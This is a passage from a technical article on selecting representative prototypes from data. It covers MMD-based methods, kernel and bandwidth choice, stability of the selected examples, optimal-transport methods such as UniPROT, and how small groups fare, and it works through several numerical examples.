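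Later work made thinning easier to use. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (2021) applies it with the user's own kernel, where the original needed a second, less smooth one. *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time* (2021) reduces the cost, which was about n² kernel evaluations. Carrell and colleagues then replaced the dimension with a property of the actual data, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be these eigenvalues in decreasing order. For any r, up to constants and with high probability, halving gives

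$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\lesssim\frac{r\log m}{m^2}+\lambda_{r+1}\left(\frac1m-\frac1n\right).$$

If a few directions in the feature space account for nearly all the variation, a small r makes the last term negligible, and the MMD falls almost as fast as 1/m. One application in Carrell and colleagues' paper is speeding up the attention step in transformers, where nobody needs to look at the selected points.

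### Points that need not be real examples

Prototype selection can only choose points in the dataset. On the five points, an equal-weight summary by 1 and 6 has a squared MMD of 0.092. Replacing 6 with 6.5, midway between 6 and 7, would lower this to 0.061, but 6.5 is not one of the data points.

In *Weighted Quantization Using MMD*, Belhadji, Sharp and Marzouk (2025) look for such positions directly. Their algorithm moves all m points together and recomputes the best unconstrained weights at every step. It is designed to reach a state in which the witness function is zero and flat at each of the m points, so that neither a small change of weight nor a small move would help. With a single point and a Gaussian kernel, it reduces to mean shift, a standard method that climbs to a peak of μ_P.

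They tested the method by using ten points to summarise 1,000 points from a mixture of five Gaussians in 100 dimensions. Over 100 random starts, its worst result was better than the worst result of any other method compared, including k-means. On MNIST, it started from images of random noise and ended with recognisable digits. However, these prototypes are synthetic images, so they have no original records for a reader to look up.

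Mehraban and Pichler use stochastic gradient descent, which draws two random data points at each step and slightly adjusts the prototypes' positions. Their weights sum to one, and they drop any prototype whose best weight is negative. With five prototypes for an exponential distribution, their MMDs range from 0.42 to 2.31 depending on the kernel's bandwidth and smoothness, so no universal threshold defines a small MMD.

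Simple greedy selection may be enough for a short list of real examples. Belhadji and colleagues remark that some methods designed for good convergence rates often do worse in practice than simple greedy ones when the number of prototypes, m, is small.

### A worked case

Suppose 1,000 images form 20 well-separated groups of 50. Two different images from the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and images from different groups have a similarity of 0. Then ‖μ_P‖² is 0.0402 and C is about 0.96. MMD-critic takes one image from each group before it takes a second from any. The table shows the squared MMD.

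| Prototypes | Random subset (expected) | MMD-critic | Same images, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0951 | 0.0598 | 0.0240 |
| 20 | 0.0471 | 0.0098 | 0.0079 |
| 21 | 0.0448 | 0.0110 | 0.0077 |
| 40 | 0.0231 | 0.0048 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.0086 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| 180 | 0.0044 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The usual advice is to plot the error against the number of prototypes, m, and stop where the curve flattens. Between 10 and 20 prototypes, each new one lowers the squared MMD by 0.005 on average. Between 20 and 40 the average is 0.00025, so the curve flattens at 20, the number of groups. The 21st prototype raises the error because one group then counts twice. Computing the error for a few more prototypes is therefore worth doing before stopping.

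A 1/m curve eventually looks flat even for random subsets, so the ratio of squared MMD to the random baseline is a safer guide. Here the ratio falls from 0.63 at 10 prototypes to 0.21 at 20 and is still 0.21 at 180, because the method has no structure left to exploit after the twentieth prototype. At every multiple of 20, the method's squared MMD is 0.2 × (1/m − 1/n), which is the last term in the bound from Carrell and colleagues with r = 20, since the 21st eigenvalue is 0.2. The 20 prototypes match the data about as well as 89 random images would. With real data, it is worth drawing about a hundred random subsets, as Pronzato did, to see how much their MMDs vary.

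The sample's error sets an upper limit on m. If the 1,000 images are independent draws from a larger population, their expected squared MMD to that population is about C/n, or 0.00096. MMD-critic gets below this at 180 prototypes, and from then on most of the summary's error comes from the sample. Chen and colleagues saw the same limit when they ran herding on 100,000 draws from a known distribution. The error relative to the draws kept falling, while the error relative to the distribution levelled off.

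With M equal to zero here, Teymur and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the squared MMD for 20 prototypes is at most 0.29. The actual value is 0.0098, and the random baseline is 0.047. The bound is too loose to help choose m, so the choice must be based on the measured curve.

### Accurate averages and useful examples

Someone who wants to compute averages from the summary has good reason to use all 180 prototypes, but the first 20 are enough to show every group in the dataset. With only ten, half the groups would be missing, and the MMD would not show which ones.

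Summaries with the same MMD can also differ in how useful they are to a reader. In this example, any of the 50 images in a group gives the same value, so there are 50²⁰ summaries of 20 images that are equally good by MMD. Some show a clear specimen of every group, and others show smudged ones. Real data rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties like the one between 6 and 7 in the five-point example are common.

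Optimising the weights can make a summary more accurate while making the selected points slightly less useful to a person looking at them. Pronzato measured the distance from the worst-covered location in the unit square to its nearest selected point. With 25 points, this distance was 0.163 for equal-weight greedy selection and 0.202 for a method that refitted unconstrained weights, although the second method had the lower MMD. Its advantage in MMD disappeared when he gave its points equal weights again, so the improvement had come from the weights.

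## How does the kernel decide what counts as representative?

Every MMD in the preceding sections depends on a kernel, and a different kernel can favour different prototypes. A point is therefore representative only under a particular notion of similarity. The analyst defines that notion by choosing how to turn each record into numbers and how close two sets of numbers must be to count as similar.

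### The same five points at three bandwidths

The table compares MMD-critic's greedy choice of two prototypes from the points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 with the best pair. Only the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel changes.

| Bandwidth | Similarity of 0 and 1 | Similarity of 1 and 6 | Greedy pair | Squared MMD | Best pair | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | tie | 0.3000 | tie | 0.3000 |
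| 1 | 0.607 | 0.000 | 1, 6 | 0.0924 | 1, 6 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.882 | 2, 6 | 0.0067 | 0, 6 | 0.0003 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, even neighbours one unit apart have a similarity of only about 2 × 10⁻²². The differences between pairs are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register, so a program that breaks ties by taking the first row would return 0 and 1 only because they come first in the file.

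At a bandwidth of 10, every similarity is high, and k(x, y) is close to 1 − (x − y)²/(2σ²). If the weights sum to one, the constant cancels and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{(\text{mean of the data}-\text{mean of the summary})^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Only the overall mean matters, much as with the linear kernel. The data have a mean of 3.2, and the pair with the closest mean is 0 and 6. MMD-critic does not select this pair because it starts with 2, the single point nearest to 3.2. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) describes how, in general, the kernel matrix approaches the identity matrix at one extreme and a matrix of ones at the other, losing all relevant information about the data in both cases.

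The squared MMD falls steeply down the table because a wider kernel is less sensitive to differences between distributions. Dividing by the value expected for a random pair doesn't correct for this, since the ratio for the best pair still falls from 1 to 0.38 and then to 0.01. Minimising the MMD is therefore not a sound way to choose a bandwidth.

Choosing the bandwidth that gives the most varied prototypes has a similar bias. *QSMP* (2026), a method for finding representative stretches of a time series, keeps the bandwidth whose selected examples are furthest apart. The candidates were 0.5, 0.9, 1, 2 and 3, and this rule picked 3 in eleven of the twenty runs and 2 in the other nine, because a wider kernel spreads the selected examples further apart whatever the data look like.

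### Rules for setting the bandwidth

The most common default is the median heuristic, which bases the bandwidth on the median pairwise distance. Garreau and colleagues define it as √(H/2), where H is the median squared distance, and note that some authors use √H. Half of all pairs then have a similarity of at least 0.37 with √(H/2), or at least 0.61 with √H. This keeps the similarities from all being near 0 or all near 1, but the median distance may be the wrong scale for the data. In a dataset with three or more equal, well-separated groups, most pairs join points from different groups, so the bandwidth reflects the gaps between groups and the kernel blurs the groups together.

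For the five points, H is 20.5, so the two versions give bandwidths of 3.20 and 4.53. MMD-critic selects 2 and 7 as prototypes with the first bandwidth and 2 and 6 with the second, so a difference in convention that few users would notice changes one of the two prototypes.

A rule from two-sample testing has a clearer aim, which is to make a real difference between two samples as easy as possible to detect. It chooses the bandwidth that maximises the squared MMD relative to its sampling noise. Garreau and colleagues found that the median heuristic came close to this choice when two normal distributions had clearly different means, but was too wide when they differed in variance. In a test on images in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), the median heuristic gave a bandwidth five times the optimised one and detected the difference in 42 per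 cent of repetitions, compared with 57 per cent for the optimised bandwidth. A kernel that also learned a scale for each pixel did better still. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network as part of the kernel, because a Gaussian kernel applies the same length scale everywhere, however much the data vary from region to region.

This rule suits an analyst who wants to see how this year's customers differ from last year's. It doesn't work for summarising a single dataset, because without a second sample it has nothing to maximise.

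Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation requires labels. The analyst tries several bandwidths, selects prototypes from part of the data, classifies the rest by nearest prototype and keeps the bandwidth with the fewest errors. Garreau and colleagues describe a common grid of candidates, made by multiplying the median value by powers of two. The chosen bandwidth is good for predicting the labels, but it may hide variety within a class, because hiding that variety need not cause classification errors.

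Some kernels have no bandwidth to choose. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that the Gaussian bandwidth must be chosen carefully for each dataset, and compares the Gaussian kernel with a linear one and with one based on the distance |x − y|. Under the distance-based kernel, the best pair of the five points is again 1 and 6, although greedy selection returns 2 and 6. Multiplying all the data by a constant wouldn't change which points are selected in either case.

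None of these rules depends on what the reader would regard as similar. When the data are in meaningful units, the analyst can set the bandwidth from that judgement, because a Gaussian similarity falls to one half at a distance of 1.18 bandwidths. For example, an analyst who regards two customers as half alike when their spending differs by $100 would set the bandwidth to about $85.

### Columns, categories and pixels

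Suppose the five numbers are the orders that five customers placed, and the table also includes their account numbers.

| Orders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 1100 | 1600 | 1700 | 1000 | 1200 |

If the bandwidth stays at 1, all five customers look unrelated, because their account numbers are at least 100 apart. If the analyst raises it to 100, the similarities depend almost entirely on the account numbers, and differences in orders lower each similarity by at most 0.25 per cent. MMD-critic then selects the customers with 0 orders and 1 order, so neither frequent buyer appears in the summary.

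The usual remedy is to standardise the data by dividing each column by its standard deviation. With a bandwidth of one standard deviation, MMD-critic again selects the customers with 1 and 6 orders. Standardising removes the effect of the units, but the irrelevant account number now counts as much as the orders do. The similarity between the customers with 0 orders and 1 order is 0.19, whereas it would be 0.94 based on their orders alone.

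One-hot coding replaces a categorical column with a column of zeros and ones for each category, so any two different categories are equally far apart. Standardising those columns gives the rarest category the most influence. If 1 per cent of rows belong to a category, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its members are at least ten standard deviations from all other rows. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a paper on explaining models of tabular data, list the lack of a good similarity measure for data with both numerical and categorical columns as an open problem.

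Labels can help decide which columns matter. *Interpretable Multiple-Kernel Prototype Learning for Discriminative Representation and Feature Selection* (Hosseini and Hammer, 2019) combines several kernels in a weighted sum and learns non-negative weights that bring neighbours of the same class together and make nearby points of other classes less similar. With one kernel per column, a weight of zero removes that column, as should happen with the account numbers.

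With such a sum, MMD-critic would ignore relationships between columns, because the squared MMD would be a weighted sum of the columns' separate squared MMDs. Take a dataset with equal numbers of young rich, young poor, old rich and old poor customers. One young rich and one old poor customer match both columns exactly, so their MMD is zero, although they suggest that young customers are rich and old ones poor when age and wealth are unrelated in the data. With a Gaussian kernel on both columns at once, the MMD would be above zero because the other two combinations are missing.

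The distance between two images' raw pixels often doesn't match how similar the images look to people. If a vertical stroke of 16 black pixels is shifted sideways by one pixel, the original and shifted images share no black pixels, so their squared distance is 32. Each is only 16 from a blank image, so a Gaussian kernel on the pixels rates each stroke as more similar to the blank image than to the other stroke. Features from a trained network can be less sensitive to such shifts, but the kernel then depends on which differences the network learned to represent or discard.

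Kim and colleagues used raw pixels for the handwritten digits and network features for the dog photographs, so similarity means something different in each demonstration. They left studying the kernel's effect to future work, and Jitkrittum's 2017 slides on the paper list the effect of the image features as an open question. DEEL's library lets users select prototypes from the input data or from a model's internal representation.

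### Why distances say less in high dimensions

Adding columns can make similarity less informative, because with enough unrelated columns all rows are about equally far apart. Suppose each row has d independent columns, each normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two rows has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d). That ratio is 100 per cent for two columns, 10 per cent for 200 and 1 per cent for 20,000.

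This noise can hide real structure. If two groups are exactly 6 apart in one column and the data has 200 further columns of noise, squared distances are about 400 within a group and about 436 between groups, give or take 40 in both cases. The difference of 36 is smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs.

A bandwidth suited to the single column would make all the rows look unrelated. For two populations with different means, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) reports that tests lose power if the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d. The median heuristic's bandwidth grows at the right rate. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), its square is about twice the total variance of the columns, or roughly 400 here. With this bandwidth, typical similarities are 0.61 within a group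 and 0.58 between groups.

If the similarities between different rows were all equal, every set of m prototypes would have the same MMD. When they are almost equal, the choice of prototypes depends on small chance differences. The first prototype is roughly the row nearest to the overall mean, and in this example the noise columns determine which row that is. A two-sample test can average this noise over many pairs, but each prototype is a single row, so its noise isn't averaged out.

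The problem is worst when columns are unrelated. In real data, neighbouring pixels and many table columns vary together, so the data often behave as if they had far fewer dimensions. Dropping columns or using a compact learned representation can also reduce the problem, though the analyst then has to justify that choice too.

### Kernels that use class labels

The local kernel that Kim and colleagues tried on the digits sets the similarity of points from different classes to zero. Suppose 0 and 1 belong to class A, and 2, 6 and 7 belong to class B. With the ordinary Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, MMD-critic leaves out 2 even when it selects four prototypes, because 0 and 1 already represent that region. With the local kernel, 2 has almost no similarity to any other point, and MMD-critic selects it third, which shows the reader that class B has a member that looks like class A.

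Running the selection separately within each class also ignores similarities between classes, but the analyst must choose how many prototypes each class gets. When selection runs over the whole dataset, that number depends partly on the class's size and variety. Per-class prototypes therefore show what is typical of each class but not how common the class is. They can also include near-identical examples from two classes, such as a hurried 4 and a 9. Such pairs are redundant in a summary of handwriting, but useful to someone who wants to know why a classifier confuses the two digits.

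### Does the analyst's kernel determine the explanation?

A critic could object that the kernel, not the data, determines what the reader sees. In the customer example, carelessly including account numbers removed every frequent buyer from the summary, and nobody could have discovered this by looking at the two selected customers.

Every way of selecting examples depends on a choice of similarity. K-medoids needs a distance, and a person who picks examples by eye relies on a judgement that others cannot inspect. A kernel is explicit, so other people can criticise it, change it and run the selection again. This only helps if somebody does vary the kernel. An analyst who tries ten kernels and publishes the most pleasing summary has still picked the explanation, even though the method is explicit.

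A sensitivity check should therefore cover a range of kernels fixed in advance. *DUAL* (2025), a method for two-sample testing, offers a model. One of its options spaces the bandwidths between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the pairwise distances. DUAL also combines kernels on the original features with kernels on learned ones. For the five points, the bandwidth range runs from 1 to about 6.5. MMD-critic selects 1 and 6 up to a bandwidth of about 2.4, then 2 and 7 up to about 3.7, and 2 and 6 beyond that. The next table gives each pair's score under three kernels, including a very wide one.

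| Pair | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | Bandwidth 3.2 | Bandwidth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 0.092 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 2, 7 | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| 2, 6 | 0.187 | 0.061 | 0.007 |

All three pairs have one point from each group, so a reader would learn about both groups from any of them. The pair 1 and 6 has the lowest MMD of the three in every column, even where MMD-critic chose another pair. Much of the apparent disagreement between kernels therefore comes from the greedy search, and readers could not have told this from the selected points alone.

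A useful report would state the representation, the kernel, the bandwidth and the rule used to set it. It would also show which prototypes and groups persist across the range of bandwidths, and score each summary under the other kernels. Each score should be listed with the random baseline for the same kernel, because raw MMDs from different kernels are not comparable.

### How stable are selected prototypes?

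The selection can also change with the sample, even when the kernel stays fixed. In *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025) measured how much selections varied between samples for eight methods on 15 datasets. They ran each method on ten overlapping training sets and compared the selected rows by Jaccard similarity, the number of rows in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.225 for their own most stable method and 0.076 for SPOTGreedy, which selects by optimal transport distance. The eight methods did not include MMD-critic or ProtoDash.

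These figures depend heavily on how many rows a method keeps, so they are less alarming than they look. Any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their rows. Eckert and colleagues' method kept about 23 per cent of the rows and SPOTGreedy about 8 per cent, so random selections of those sizes would have scored roughly 0.11 and 0.04. Both methods are about twice as stable as random selection, and most of the difference between them comes from the size of the selection. SPOTGreedy also tied for the best average classification score, which suggests that different rows can often serve equally well.

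Selection frequencies would give a reader more information about individual prototypes. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) uses them to choose features, repeating the selection on many resamples of the data and by default keeping the features selected in at least 70 per cent of them. That threshold should not be applied directly to prototypes, because a bootstrap resample, which draws n rows with replacement, leaves out any given row about 37 per cent of the time. Even a prototype that is selected whenever its row is present would appear in only about 63 per cent of the resamples. The frequency should therefore be calculated only over the resamples that contain the row.

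When near-duplicates can replace one another as prototypes, it is better to compare the groups that the prototypes represent. The analyst assigns every data point to its most similar prototype, repeats the selection on a resample, matches the new groups to the old and counts how many points stay in the same group. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) did this kind of comparison for a model that sorts 4,788 survey respondents into five types. Over 20 resamples, agreement with the original assignment averaged 73 per cent and ranged from 49 to 91 per cent. Yet within each resample the model assigned respondents to their types with an average probability of 0.97, so high probabilities in a single fit were a poor guide to whether another sample would produce the same groups.

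## Do small groups get a place, and should prototypes count equally?

A group of data points can be distinct under every reasonable kernel and still get no prototype because it is small. Whether it gets one depends on how much leaving it out worsens the summary and on whether all prototypes must have equal weight.

### The cost of leaving out one per cent

If a rare group makes up a share e of the data, the mean embedding of all the data is μ_P = (1 − e)μ_R + eμ_G, where μ_G is the group's mean embedding and μ_R is that of the remaining data. Suppose the group's members are almost identical to each other and have no similarity to any other point. A weighted summary that omits the group but reproduces the rest perfectly then differs from μ_P only by eμ_G, so its squared MMD is e². If the weights have to sum to one, the group's weight goes to the other prototypes and the squared MMD becomes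 e²(1 + ‖μ_R‖²), which is at most 2e².

Omitting a 1 per cent group therefore adds an error of between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The expected sampling error in a dataset of 1,000 varied points is about 0.001 on the same scale, so nobody would notice the missing group from the MMD alone.

An equal-weight summary of m prototypes has a further difficulty. A single prototype from the rare group gets a weight of 1/m, whatever the group's true share, and the squared MMD is then

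$$\left(\frac1m-e\right)^2\left(1+\|\mu_R\|^2\right).$$

Including the group gives a lower squared MMD than omitting it only if m exceeds 1/(2e). For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data, that means more than 50 prototypes. In a summary of ten, including the group gives it ten times its true share and makes the squared MMD 81 times what it would be if the group were omitted.

A weighted summary can include the group at its true share with no error. But the improvement is still only about e², so a greedy method adds the group late. ProtoDash picks the candidate with the highest witness value, so it will not choose a member of the rare group, whose value is 0.01, until every candidate outside the group falls below that. It may also stop before it reaches the group. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used ten prototypes for each health questionnaire because the improvement beyond ten was incremental.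 A group of 59 people among the 5,924 respondents could easily go unrepresented under that rule.

The calculation is idealised in two ways. Real groups have some spread, which raises the threshold for equal weights. If the members have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another and to their prototype, for example, it rises from 50 to between 56 and 63. And a few prototypes rarely reproduce the rest of the data exactly. Suppose that the data consist of several tight, unrelated groups with shares p_g, and that c_g of the m prototypes come from group g. Then

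$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_g\left(p_g-\frac{c_g}{m}\right)^2 .$$

Minimising this is equivalent to allotting m parliamentary seats to parties by the largest-remainder rule. With nine groups of 11 per cent and one of 1 per cent, nine prototypes from the large groups give a squared MMD of 0.0001. A tenth prototype raises it to 0.0090, whether it comes from the rare group or duplicates a large one. The rare group can therefore receive a prototype well before the fiftieth, but only because both choices give the same error. An analyst who looks for the lowest error will stop at nine.

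### Moving the data to the prototypes

Optimal transport offers another way to score a summary. A transport plan specifies how much mass γᵢⱼ moves from data point xᵢ to prototype zⱼ. Each unit of mass costs c(xᵢ, zⱼ) to move, where c is usually a distance, and the score is the total cost of the cheapest plan. If the prototypes can have any weights, the cheapest plan sends every data point to its nearest prototype, so the cost is

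$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_j\,c(x_i,z_j).$$

This is the K-medoids objective. Chanda and colleagues point out that K-medoids learns weights implicitly, since each prototype's weight is the fraction of the data that moves to it. With 1 and 6 as prototypes for the points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, the objective is 0.6 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. These are the true shares of the two groups, whereas the best MMD weights were 0.443 and 0.321.

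The 2021 method SPOT selects prototypes by this objective and learns their weights at the same time. Subtracting the cost from a constant β at least as large as the greatest distance gives a score to maximise, with the score of the empty set defined as zero. The score is monotone, because adding a prototype never lengthens the distance from a data point to its nearest prototype. It is also submodular, because earlier prototypes may already have shortened that distance, leaving less for a new one to gain. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63 per cent of the best score for any data and any non-negative cost, without the restrictions on the kernel matrix that MMD-critic needs.

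The constant β makes this guarantee less impressive. On the five points, with β = 7, the best pair scores 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. The point 2 alone scores 7 − 2.4 = 4.6, which is 72 per cent of that.

### What each distance penalises

Suppose a shop has 100 registered customers, of whom 50 have never placed an order, 49 have placed two, and one has placed 200. The summary can have two prototypes. The table gives results for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 with the best non-negative weights, and for transport with learned weights.

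| Prototypes | Squared MMD | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |
| 0 and 200 | 0.2357 | 0.98 |
| 2 and 200 | 0.2454 | 1.00 |

Minimising the MMD selects the two common kinds of customer, those with no orders and those with two, and leaves out the heavy buyer with 200. Minimising the transport distance selects 0 and 200 instead, so the customer with no orders also represents the 49 who placed two. This is because moving one customer by 198 orders adds about twice as much to the transport distance as moving 49 customers by two orders each.

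The two distances favour different pairs for two reasons. First, a Gaussian similarity is practically zero beyond a few bandwidths, so the MMD would be the same whether the heavy buyer had placed 20 orders or 20,000. The transport cost of omitting that customer grows in proportion to the distance, and the preferred pair changes once the customer's orders exceed 100. Second, the MMD squares the group's share. Even with the kernel −|x − y|, which does not level off, 0 and 2 is still the better pair. When the weights sum to one, its squared MMD is 0.04, compared with 0.95 for 0 and 200.

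Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) describe the first difference in general terms in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*. When a whole distribution shifts, the transport distance between its old and new positions equals the size of the shift, while the MMD also depends on the kernel and on how smooth the distribution is. They also note that the MMD takes less computation and is less affected by sampling error.

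Sinkhorn divergences lie between ordinary transport and MMD. They penalise transport plans for departing from an even-handed plan that spreads each point's mass over all the destinations, and they correct for the bias this penalty introduces. With no penalty they equal the ordinary transport cost, and as the penalty grows very large they approach half the squared MMD for a kernel equal to minus the transport cost.

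Transport's sensitivity to distance can be useful or a nuisance. The customer with 200 orders may be the shop's most valuable buyer, or the figure may be a typing error with two extra zeros. In both cases, half of the transport summary goes to that record, and the summary no longer shows that almost half the customers place two orders.

### Equal weights under transport

UniPROT, by Chanda and colleagues, combines transport with equal weights. It aims to choose k prototypes, each with a mass of 1/k, that minimise the cost of moving the data onto them. A data point cannot always go to its nearest prototype, because that prototype may already have its full share of the mass. If 1 and 6 represent the five points equally, the left-hand group has 0.6 of the mass but its prototype can take only 0.5. The remaining 0.1 has to move from 2 to 6, which raises the total cost from 0.6 to 0.9.

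Equal weighting also removes the diminishing returns that K-medoids has. Chanda and colleagues multiply the score by the number of prototypes and show that the result is super-additive, meaning that two separate sets of prototypes combined score at least the sum of their individual scores. With β = 7, the point 1 alone scores 4.4, because it has to represent the whole dataset, and the point 6 alone scores 3.8. Together they score 2 × (7 − 0.9) = 12.2, which is more than the sum of 8.2. Greedy selection has no general guarantee for such a function.

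Partial transport solves this by fixing the final number of prototypes, k, in advance. Each prototype takes one full unit of mass, each data point can supply at most k/n units, and some of the data can remain unmatched until all k prototypes are in place. For k = 2, each of the five points can supply 0.4 units. Point 1 alone now takes all the mass at 1 and 0 and half the mass at 2, for a score of 6.4. Point 6 alone scores 5.8. The pair still scores 12.2, which is now exactly the sum of their separate scores. Points 6 and 7 score 5.8 and 5.6 separately but only 7.4 together, because they draw mass from the same nearby data.

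*Partial Wasserstein Covering* (2021) includes a lemma that proves diminishing returns for this kind of objective in general. It also shows, by a reduction from set cover, that a closely related selection problem is NP-hard, so an approximate method is the realistic choice. Once all k prototypes are chosen, the partial and full problems have the same score, so the 63 per cent guarantee also holds for the equal-weight problem that Chanda and colleagues started with.

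As with SPOT, the 63 per cent is a fraction of a score that includes β. On the five points, 63 per cent of the best score is about 7.7. The pair 0 and 1 exceeds this with a score of 8.6, although it leaves out the right-hand group.

Solving a transport problem for every candidate would also be slow, so the practical version of UniPROT keeps existing assignments fixed and fills each candidate from the remaining mass. This reduces the computation to roughly that of greedy K-medoids. On MNIST, the approximate gains were close to the exact ones.

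The faster version is guaranteed to reach at least a fraction 1 − e^(−α) of the best possible score. Here α is the smallest value, over all candidates, of the average similarity to the n/k least similar data points divided by the average similarity to the n/k most similar. Similarity is defined as β minus the distance, so α depends on the arbitrary constant β. For two prototypes on the five points, increasing β from 7 to 70 raises the guaranteed fraction from 7 to 60 per cent without changing the problem. The guarantee about the actual transport cost gets weaker, because the score is now mostly the constant.

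### Does changing the distance help a rare group?

If the 1 per cent group lies at a distance D from the rest of the data, leaving it out adds eD to the transport distance when prototypes have equal weights. Including one prototype from it adds |1/m − e|·D, because the prototype has to take in mass from elsewhere to fill its quota. Inclusion gives the smaller total only if m exceeds 1/(2e), so UniPROT has the same threshold of 50 prototypes as the MMD. Moving the group further away doesn't change this threshold, because D multiplies both terms. With learned weights the threshold disappears, and a distant group can get a prototype early.

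With equal weights, a small group's prototype may also be the member that most resembles the majority. On the five points, with 1 as the other prototype, learned weights give an error of 0.6 whether 6 or 7 is chosen. Equal weights give an error of 0.9 for 6 and 1.0 for 7, because the right-hand prototype takes some mass from the left-hand group and 6 is closer to that group.

Above the threshold, equal weights can benefit a minority. Suppose a group has 5 per cent of the data and the summary has 200 prototypes. If the group is compact and far from the others, equal weighting gives it about ten prototypes. K-medoids may give it only one, with a weight of 0.05, because more would hardly shorten any distances. Ten examples show more of the group's variety than one does, and they make a nearest-prototype classifier more likely to recognise its members. But a compact majority gains in the same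 way, as the digit 1 did under MMD-critic. Equal weights make the number of prototypes roughly proportional to a group's share of the data, so small groups still get fewer than large ones.

### UniPROT's experiments

Chanda and colleagues tested UniPROT on images by selecting prototypes, without using labels, from a candidate set with equal numbers of each class to represent a target set with unequal numbers. One target was a version of the CIFAR10 photographs in which some classes are much rarer than others. In the MNIST targets, two digits each made up either 5 or 3 per cent of the images. A nearest-prototype classifier then labelled the target images. It was generally more accurate on the rare classes with UniPROT's prototypes than with those from K-medoids, and Chanda and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on the common classes.

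These results fit the argument about larger summaries, but they are not evidence about how people read weights. The classifier did not use the K-medoids weights because they reduced its accuracy, so both sets of prototypes counted equally in the test. The comparison also leaves out MMD-critic, another equal-weight method, which would have helped separate the effect of equal weights from that of transport.

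A second set of experiments used selection to train language models on MathInstruct, a dataset of about 260,000 mathematical exercises with answers. The exercises come from 14 sources, the largest almost 300 times the size of the smallest. At each training step, UniPROT chose 64 examples from a batch of 128 to represent the whole batch. It compared examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model. The table shows the average score of Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks.

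| Method | Selecting within each source | Selecting from the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 60.22 | 60.15 |
| CoLM | 60.59 | 60.53 |
| GREATS | 60.96 | 60.73 |
| UniPROT | 62.68 | 62.19 |

Ordinary training without selection scored 59.50. Chanda and colleagues say this baseline used the whole batch, but a table in their appendix gives the same scores for a batch size of 64, so it is unclear how many examples it used at each step.

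GradNorm keeps the examples with the largest gradients, and CoLM uses K-medoids. In its original form, CoLM keeps every example from the small sources and selects only among examples from the large ones, so it already protects small groups in another way. Chanda and colleagues interpret GREATS as reducing a linear-kernel MMD between the gradients of the selected examples and those of a separate validation set. Their table therefore compares transport with the MMD indirectly. The comparison is imperfect because they gave GREATS random training examples in place of a validation set, and because a linear kernel matches only the average gradient.

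About three quarters of UniPROT's lead over GREATS in the whole-batch column comes from one benchmark, SimulEq, which tests systems of equations and on which UniPROT scored 68.28 and GREATS 61.92. On two smaller models, UniPROT's average beat the best alternative by 0.5 and 1.2 points. On three language-understanding tasks without source labels, it averaged 92.41 and GREATS 92.12. The advantage is fairly consistent but often small. The experiments do not show that it came from better treatment of the small sources, because the benchmarks do not measure performance on each source separately.

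### Are unequal weights easier or harder to understand?

Gurumoorthy and colleagues argue that weights let readers judge the importance of each prototype, and that requiring non-negative weights makes the comparison more natural. In the UniPROT paper, Chanda and colleagues argue that weighted prototypes are hard to interpret, that uneven emphasis can bias human perception, and that minorities suffer because their prototypes tend to get low weights. The disagreement is partly within one research group, since Gurumoorthy also co-wrote the UniPROT paper.

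The argument for non-negative weights is sound, because a reader could easily mistake a prototype with a negative weight for an example of the data. But it doesn't show that unequal positive weights are easier to read than equal ones, and readers may wrongly take MMD weights for shares of the data.

K-medoids weights do not have that problem. A weight of 0.01 means that the prototype is the nearest one for 1 per cent of the data. Chanda and colleagues found very uneven K-medoids weights on CIFAR10, whose standard version has the same number of images in every class, so a low weight there cannot simply mean that the image comes from a rare class. A prototype in a common class can also have a low weight if several prototypes share that class's images.

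The claim about minorities combines the question of whether a small group gets a prototype with the question of how much attention a reader pays to it. The rare-group calculation contradicts the claim on the first question when summaries are short. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the data, a weighted list of ten prototypes can include it accurately, while an equal-weight list must either leave it out or make it look like a tenth of the data. Chanda and colleagues have a better case for long summaries, where equal weighting can give a compact minority more examples. They also have a point about quality, because a poor prototype for a group with weight e adds to the transport cost only in proportion to e, so the objective does little to ensure that a rare group's prototype is a good one.

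The second question is about how people understand prototypes, and neither paper tested that. ProtoDash's expert checks did not compare how well people understood the prototypes with and without weights. Chanda and colleagues cite a cognitive psychology textbook for their claim about perception, and they marked the questions about human participants in their paper's checklist as not applicable. A direct test would show two groups the same prototypes but show the weights to only one group. It would then ask both groups to estimate how common each kind of example is and to say which kinds they would investigate further.

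### Choosing for coverage

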